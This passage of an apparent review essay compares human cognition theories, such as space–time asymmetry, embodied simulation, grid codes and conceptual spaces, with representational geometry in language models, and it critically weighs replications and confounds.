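Conceptual metaphor theory predicts that people depend on concrete domains to think about abstract ones more than the reverse. English speakers often describe durations as lengths, as in "a long meeting", and less often describe distances as durations, as in "my brothers live five minutes apart". If thought has the same asymmetry, a line's length should affect people's estimates of its duration more than its duration affects their estimates of its length.

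*Time in the mind* (Casasanto and Boroditsky, 2008) tested this without using language in the stimuli or responses. In the first of six experiments, a line grew across a screen for one to five seconds, and participants then reproduced either its length or its duration with mouse clicks. Every length appeared with every duration, so neither predicted the other. Participants judged longer lines to have lasted longer, but a line's duration didn't affect their judgments of its length.

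In *Space for thinking*, Casasanto (2010) explains how the other experiments addressed simpler explanations. The asymmetry remained when participants knew in advance which quantity to judge, when a tone marked the duration, and when the line was replaced by a moving dot, which never showed the whole length at once. It was smallest with stationary lines.

Casasanto compares three views of how people represent space and time. If each depends equally on the other, they should interfere equally with judgements of each other. If time depends on space, as the metaphors imply, space should interfere more with judgements of time than time does with judgements of space. The psychologist Gregory Murphy proposed that the two domains are independent but similar in structure, which would explain why people use the same words for both. If he is right, neither should interfere with the other. The six experiments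 supported the view that time depends on space, and *Space and time in the child's mind* reports the same asymmetry in Dutch and Brazilian children.

Later experiments found a less regular pattern. Bratzke and Ulrich (2025), in *Space–time interference between the length and duration of static lines*, point out that growing lines differ in speed, which could bias the answers without any link between the ideas of space and time. Suppose two lines each grow for 3 seconds, one to 300 pixels and the other to 600, so their speeds are 100 and 200 pixels per second. People tend to remember quantities as closer to the average than they were, so they might remember speeds of 110 and 190. If they judge the duration by redrawing each line in their heads at those speeds, the short line takes 300/110 = 2.7 seconds and the long one 600/190 = 3.2 seconds.

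Bratzke and Ulrich therefore used stationary lines and had participants mark their estimates on a scale from "very short" to "very long". The table shows how much the estimates changed, on a 100-point scale, as the irrelevant quantity went from its lowest to its highest value.

| Experiment | Participants learned what to judge | Durations | Effect of length on judged duration | Effect of duration on judged length |
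|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the line | 0.2–1 s | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | Before the line | 0.2–1 s | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Before the line | 1–5 s | −0.8 | 1.6 |

Only the first experiment showed the predicted asymmetry. In the other two, the effect of length on judged duration was too small to distinguish from zero. Marking a duration on a line could have mixed space into the estimates, but that should have strengthened the effect of length. Bratzke and Ulrich also cite a preregistered replication that used the original growing lines and found no consistent asymmetry. Several other studies reproduced it, including some with still lines, so the asymmetry seems to depend on details of the task.

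The record for related effects is also mixed. A 2003 experiment found that seeing a small number makes people quicker to notice something on their left, and a large number something on their right. For the *Registered Replication Report on Fischer, Castel, Dodd, and Pratt (2003)*, 17 laboratories tested 1,105 people, and the effect went in the predicted direction exactly half the time. Lera Boroditsky reported in 2001 that Mandarin speakers think of time as vertical more than English speakers do, but *English and Mandarin speakers think about time* (Boroditsky, 2011) describes later results from the same method as inconsistent.

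One of her earlier findings has fared better in replication. A meeting moved "forward" two days from Wednesday could be on Monday or Friday, and spatial pictures shown beforehand influence which day people choose. FORRT's *Metaphoric structuring*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this work. The meeting question uses words, unlike the line experiments. Bratzke and Ulrich suggest that conceptual metaphor theory may explain interference between space and time in language and other symbols, while interference between lines and durations comes from perceptual memory.

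That would leave the theory strongest in the only domain where a text-trained model can be compared with people. But the model evidence doesn't yet bear on the disputed point, because the match that Cowley and colleagues found between war and argument is the same in both directions. It therefore fits Murphy's view at least as well as Lakoff and Johnson's.

The shape of time in language models also differs from the usual account of how people represent it. *Are past and future symmetric in mental time line?* describes evidence that people represent time as a line running from left to right. Language models arrange months in a circle and historical years along an open curve. Neither shape runs from left to right unless something links it to those words, and the calendar studies didn't test for such a link.

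### Embodied simulation

On Barsalou's account, understanding a sentence about an action involves partly re-running the action. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak tested this in 2002 by asking people whether sentences made sense. Participants answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body to press a button. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved towards themselves after reading "Open the drawer". This action-sentence compatibility effect also appeared with sentences about telling somebody a story, which involve no physical transfer, so simulation seemed to extend to abstract meaning.

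In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues published a preregistered attempt to replicate one version of the effect in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

Other evidence also supports embodied simulation. Brain scans show, for instance, that reading "kick" activates areas of motor cortex close to those that control the foot. But in 2008, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that such results don't show what the activity is for. A reader might first understand "kick" through an abstract concept, and activity might then spread to the motor system. Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell, but salivating wasn't how they recognized it. Mahon and Caramazza also cite people with brain damage who can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and explain what it is for.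 They propose that concepts have an abstract core, which sensory and motor information makes richer and more specific.

What a language model lacks depends on which of these accounts is right. If Barsalou is right, understanding consists of re-running experience, and a model trained only on text has none to re-run. If Mahon and Caramazza are right, such a model could have the abstract core and lack only some of the detail. Qihui Xu and colleagues found that models matched people better on non-sensorimotor ratings than on motor ones, which is what we would expect if Mahon and Caramazza are right. The finding is also compatible with Barsalou's account, since a model could learn from text how people rate words without understanding them as people do.

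None of the model cases tests simulation directly, because a text-only model has no arm whose movement a sentence could speed up or slow down. Models listed fewer emotions and other internal states for abstract nouns than people did, which is the closest thing to a mismatch. But people may list more of these states because their abstract concepts are linked to them, as Mahon and Caramazza would expect.

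### Cognitive maps

Tolman's theory concerned real mazes. Its extension to abstract thought predicts that the brain uses the same codes for concepts as for places. Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens tested this in 2016 with drawings of birds that differed only in neck and leg length, so each bird was a point in a two-dimensional space. Participants learned to associate certain birds with Christmas symbols. In a brain scanner, they then watched a bird change shape and imagined how the change would continue.

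A change of shape is a movement through this space. If the neck and legs grow at the same rate, the direction is 45°, and if only the neck grows, it is 0°. The triangular lattice on which a grid cell fires looks the same after a turn of 60°. A signal from many such cells with aligned lattices should therefore vary with the direction of movement θ roughly as

signal = a + b cos(6(θ − φ))

where φ is the orientation of the lattice. If φ is 10°, the signal peaks at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and is weakest halfway between. Researchers had already found this sixfold pattern in people exploring a virtual arena. Constantinescu and colleagues found it for the birds too, in the entorhinal cortex and in parts of the frontal lobe.

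In 2018, Jacob Bellmund, Peter Gärdenfors, Edvard Moser and Christian Doeller generalized from findings like this one. They suggested that place cells and grid cells provide the format for conceptual spaces, with the dimensions of a concept serving as axes instead of north and east.

A brain scan measures blood flow in regions containing many thousands of cells, so a sixfold signal is only indirect evidence of grid cells. The birds are also a modest step towards abstraction, because neck length is itself a physical distance. A deeper problem is that the hippocampus and its neighbours may encode relations of all kinds, with physical space as one example. If so, a shared code for birds and rooms wouldn't mean that people use spatial thinking to think about birds.

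Another human experiment closely resembles the task in which Llama read a random walk over a hidden grid of words. In 2017, Mona Garvert and colleagues showed people a series of objects whose order followed a hidden network of links. A day later, the similarity of responses in the entorhinal cortex reflected how far apart the objects were in the network. Core Francisco Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama's activations. The human result may also share the Llama result's weakness, since a brain that stores only links could produce this pattern by mixing its responses to neighbouring objects.

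The links that Qin and colleagues found for families and other named relations differ from the coordinate code that Bellmund and colleagues propose. Haiku's representation of character count looks more like place cells, although it covers only one dimension. None of these studies looked for a sixfold signal. The grid of words would be a reasonable place to look for one, because researchers can steer Llama's activations across it in any direction.

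### Conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors's theory makes predictions about distance and about what lies between. Concepts that people find similar should be close together. A point y is between x and z if going through it adds nothing to the distance:

d(x, y) + d(y, z) = d(x, z)

Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex, meaning that if two points belong to a concept, so does every point between them. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too.

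Colour provides some of the best evidence. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips. In 2010, the linguist Gerhard Jäger found that the languages' colour categories were close to convex in a standard colour space, even though the languages divide that space very differently.

Similarity judgements in other domains are harder to turn into distances. A distance has to be the same in both directions, but Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A distance also can't be longer than a detour. As Tversky pointed out, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all. Gärdenfors can answer that people give different weights to the dimensions in different comparisons, for example

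d(x, y) = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)²)

with a large w₁ when location matters and a large w₂ when politics does. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a suitable choice of weights can accommodate many results.

Several model cases match the theory on similarity. In work led by Ningyu Xu, for example, distances between activations tracked people's judgements of how similar objects are. Betweenness is a stricter test. Models have meaningful activations between two weekdays but not between two countries. The result for countries seems right, since nothing is halfway between France and China the way orange is halfway between red and yellow.

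Even for weekdays, "between" has to be defined along the curve, because a straight line from one day to another can skip the days in the middle. Wurgaft and colleagues' distances along the curve therefore come closer to what Gärdenfors's theory requires than straight-line distances do.

The category vectors that Kiho Park and colleagues derived fit the theory less well. They represent all animals as belonging equally to the category, whereas some members of a category in a conceptual space are more central than others. People do rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Gemma may encode how typical each bird is somewhere other than in the category vector.

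### Movement as a change of state

Theories of motor control instead predict how one state leads to the next. In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys making straight and curved reaches. They treated the firing rates of all the recorded neurons as one point in a high-dimensional space and followed it through time. In some planes of this space, the point rotated in a consistent way during every reach, even when the hand moved in a straight line.

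The simplest rule for such a rotation is

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

where ω sets the speed. From (1, 0), a quarter of a turn leads to (0, 1). From (0, 2), the same rule leads to (−2, 0). One rule can therefore produce many movements from different starting points, and the activity that builds up before the reach sets the starting point. The rotation is not a picture of the hand's path, so even in motor cortex the geometry of the activity needn't resemble the space in which the body moves.

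Critics have questioned how much the rotations reveal. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues showed in 2019 that neurons firing one after another in a consistent order are enough to produce them. But Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham had found in 2017 that activity in motor cortex followed a consistent rule more closely than artificial data with the same basic correlations did. The studies of written reasoning also need controls of this kind.

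Llama's rotation of numbers during addition resembles the shared rule in motor cortex, but the model reaches the sum in one step, whereas the monkey's neurons pass through all the intermediate states. Language models also have no single rule for how activations change from one layer to the next, because each layer has its own weights. The same layers run again for each token, but they also take in all the earlier text, so the latest activation alone doesn't determine what follows.

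A direct test would be to fit one rule to the steps in some written solutions and use it to predict the next state in others. The predictions would count as evidence of a shared rule only if they were more accurate than those of a model given just the words of the latest step.

### The same task for people and models

These comparisons pair experiments on models with quite different experiments on people and monkeys. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and models the same task and compared the models' activations with published findings about the human brain.

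On each trial, the participant saw one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chose left or right. A correct answer earned $5 or $25 and a wrong one earned nothing. From time to time, all the correct answers switched sides without warning. A participant who had memorized the four answers separately would have to relearn each one, but one who understood that there were two sets of rules, or contexts, could change the answers for the other three words after one mistake with "baf".

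The human data came from 41 online sessions, after the researchers excluded 17 with less than 80% of answers correct. They also tested 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and several commercial models. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first new word after the initial mistake was significantly above chance. In these sessions, accuracy fell to nearly zero at the switch, then recovered on the next word to more than 90% for people and about 80% for models.

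Zeng and Wang call the two curves strikingly alike, but they selected sessions by accuracy on the same trial where the recovery appears, which guarantees much of the likeness. A session with 13 switches, for example, needed at least 10 correct answers on that trial, or 77%, and the models' average of about 80% is close to that minimum. The frequency of inference is more informative. People showed inference much more often than models did. Only 16.2% of the open models' sessions qualified, and the share rose with model size.

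The researchers used two geometric measures. Cross-condition generalization measures how well a classifier trained to tell the two contexts apart in some conditions can do so in conditions left out of its training. For example, it might be trained on activations for "baf" and "teq" and tested on those for "zir" and "dru". A score of 0.5 is chance. The parallelism score measures whether moving from one context to the other shifts the activations in the same direction for every word. The score is 1 if the directions are identical and should be near 0 if they are unrelated.

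| Measure, across words | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the contexts apart, ordinary test | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Cross-condition generalization | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Parallelism | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The context was therefore easier to read in sessions with inference, and more similar from word to word. The identity of the word was almost perfectly readable in both groups. Even with inference, the steps for different words were far from parallel, since a parallelism score of 0.50 corresponds to an angle of about 60° between them. Because inference was more common in larger models, some of the difference between the columns may come from model size. Comparing sessions within each model would avoid this.

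The human participants provided only behavioural data. The brain data come from a 2024 study by Hristos Courellis and colleagues, who recorded from neurons in people with electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. In these patients' hippocampus, context had a similarly general format in sessions with inference. Before each new word or picture appeared, the patients showed this format mainly in sessions with inference, whereas generalization in the models was already close to 0.90 without inference and rose only to 0.93 with it. Zeng and Wang attribute this difference to the models' access to the whole history of the task, which remains in their input.

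### Training the geometry

Zeng and Wang then tested whether the geometry helps. They trained the open models to make the steps between contexts, between left and right, and between the two payoffs more parallel in activation space, without training them to predict the right answers. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 45% to 63%.

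Applying the training only to the lower third of the layers raised accuracy on that word by 5 percentage points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the training was applied to the middle third and by 21 points when it was applied to the upper third. Ordinary training on examples of the task worked better still. It raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1% and also made the context steps more parallel.

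This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry. The training procedure used the true context, response and payoff of every trial to make the steps parallel, so it also gave the models information about which hidden distinction mattered. That information may itself have helped. Training other copies with shuffled context labels would be a useful comparison. The procedure also changed the models' weights, which could affect more than the three kinds of step. A more direct test would be to shift the activation along the context direction during a single run and check whether the answers to all four words reverse.

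The result also provides little evidence of anything like physical space. A step that is the same for every word lets a model apply one correction to all of them, much as a fixed shift swapped two people's roles in the family experiments. Applying that correction doesn't require distances or routes between many positions. The resemblance to the hippocampus is therefore that both systems keep a rule separate from the items it applies to.

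### Whether similar geometry has a similar origin

Two systems can have the same geometry for different reasons. Zeng and Wang note that researchers increasingly explain this kind of geometry in the brain by limits on energy and on the wiring between neurons. A language model doesn't face the same limits. The task alone may explain the resemblance, because any system that has to apply feedback about "baf" to "teq" benefits from encoding the context the same way for both.

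Text connects models to human bodily experience more directly. People stand upright when they are happy and slump when they are sad, which may be why they speak of high and low spirits. As with war and argument, a model could learn this pattern from word statistics. The structure would then originate in human bodily experience, even though the model has no body.

In *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023) suggest a general version of this argument, that language reflects the world it comes from, so a model might learn about physical things from text alone. They tested older models by describing a walk past various objects that returned to an earlier spot, then asking what was there. After eight steps, GPT-4 was right 71% of the time on a square grid and 66% on the same grid turned by 45°. On a hexagonal grid, it did worse than guessing.

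They suggest that GPT-4's training data contained more about square layouts, which occur in tables, street plans and programming exercises about mazes. One would expect that pattern if a model's spatial knowledge comes from what people write. But a square grid is also easier to work with, because a model can keep separate totals for left–right and up–down. Comparing a common layout that requires harder calculations with a rare one that requires easier calculations would help separate the two explanations.

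Text could even transmit the asymmetry that conceptual metaphor theory predicts. English describes time in terms of space more than the reverse, so length might influence a model's judgements of duration simply because of how English speakers talk. Repeating Casasanto and Boroditsky's experiment on a model and finding the same asymmetry would therefore show a dependence between the two domains, but not that it began with the model's own experience of space.

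People don't get all such structure from their bodies either. According to *Back to the future* (2019), everyone who walks leaves the distance already covered behind them, yet some languages and cultures place the future behind and the past in front. Casasanto reports that the usual metaphors in a person's first language, such as "a long time" in English and "much time" in Spanish, predict their performance on time estimation tasks that involve no words. Teaching people new metaphors changed their estimates. Bodily experience may also not be enough to produce the asymmetry between space and time. *Space and time in episodic memory* describes earlier work that found this asymmetry in human adults and children but not in monkeys, which move through space as we do but have no language. This evidence is only suggestive, because monkeys differ from people in many other ways.

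There is better evidence that some structure comes from the body. Casasanto proposed in 2009 that people associate good things with the side of their dominant hand because acting on that side is easier. Yuki Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the 'bad' and the 'good' go*, repeated his experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries. (Yutaro Yamada, who wrote the grid study, is a different person.) Participants read about a character who likes one animal and dislikes another, then chose which to put in the box on his left and which in the box on his right. Among right-handers, 61% put the animal he likes on the right, and among left-handers, 58% put it on the left.

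The effect is modest, and there were only 154 left-handers. But left-handers grow up with the same language as right-handers, including expressions like "right-hand man", so language alone can't easily explain why their preference is reversed. A text-trained model has no dominant hand to give it a preference of its own, though it could learn that most writers associate the right with good things, and learn from a psychology paper that left-handers tend to do the opposite.
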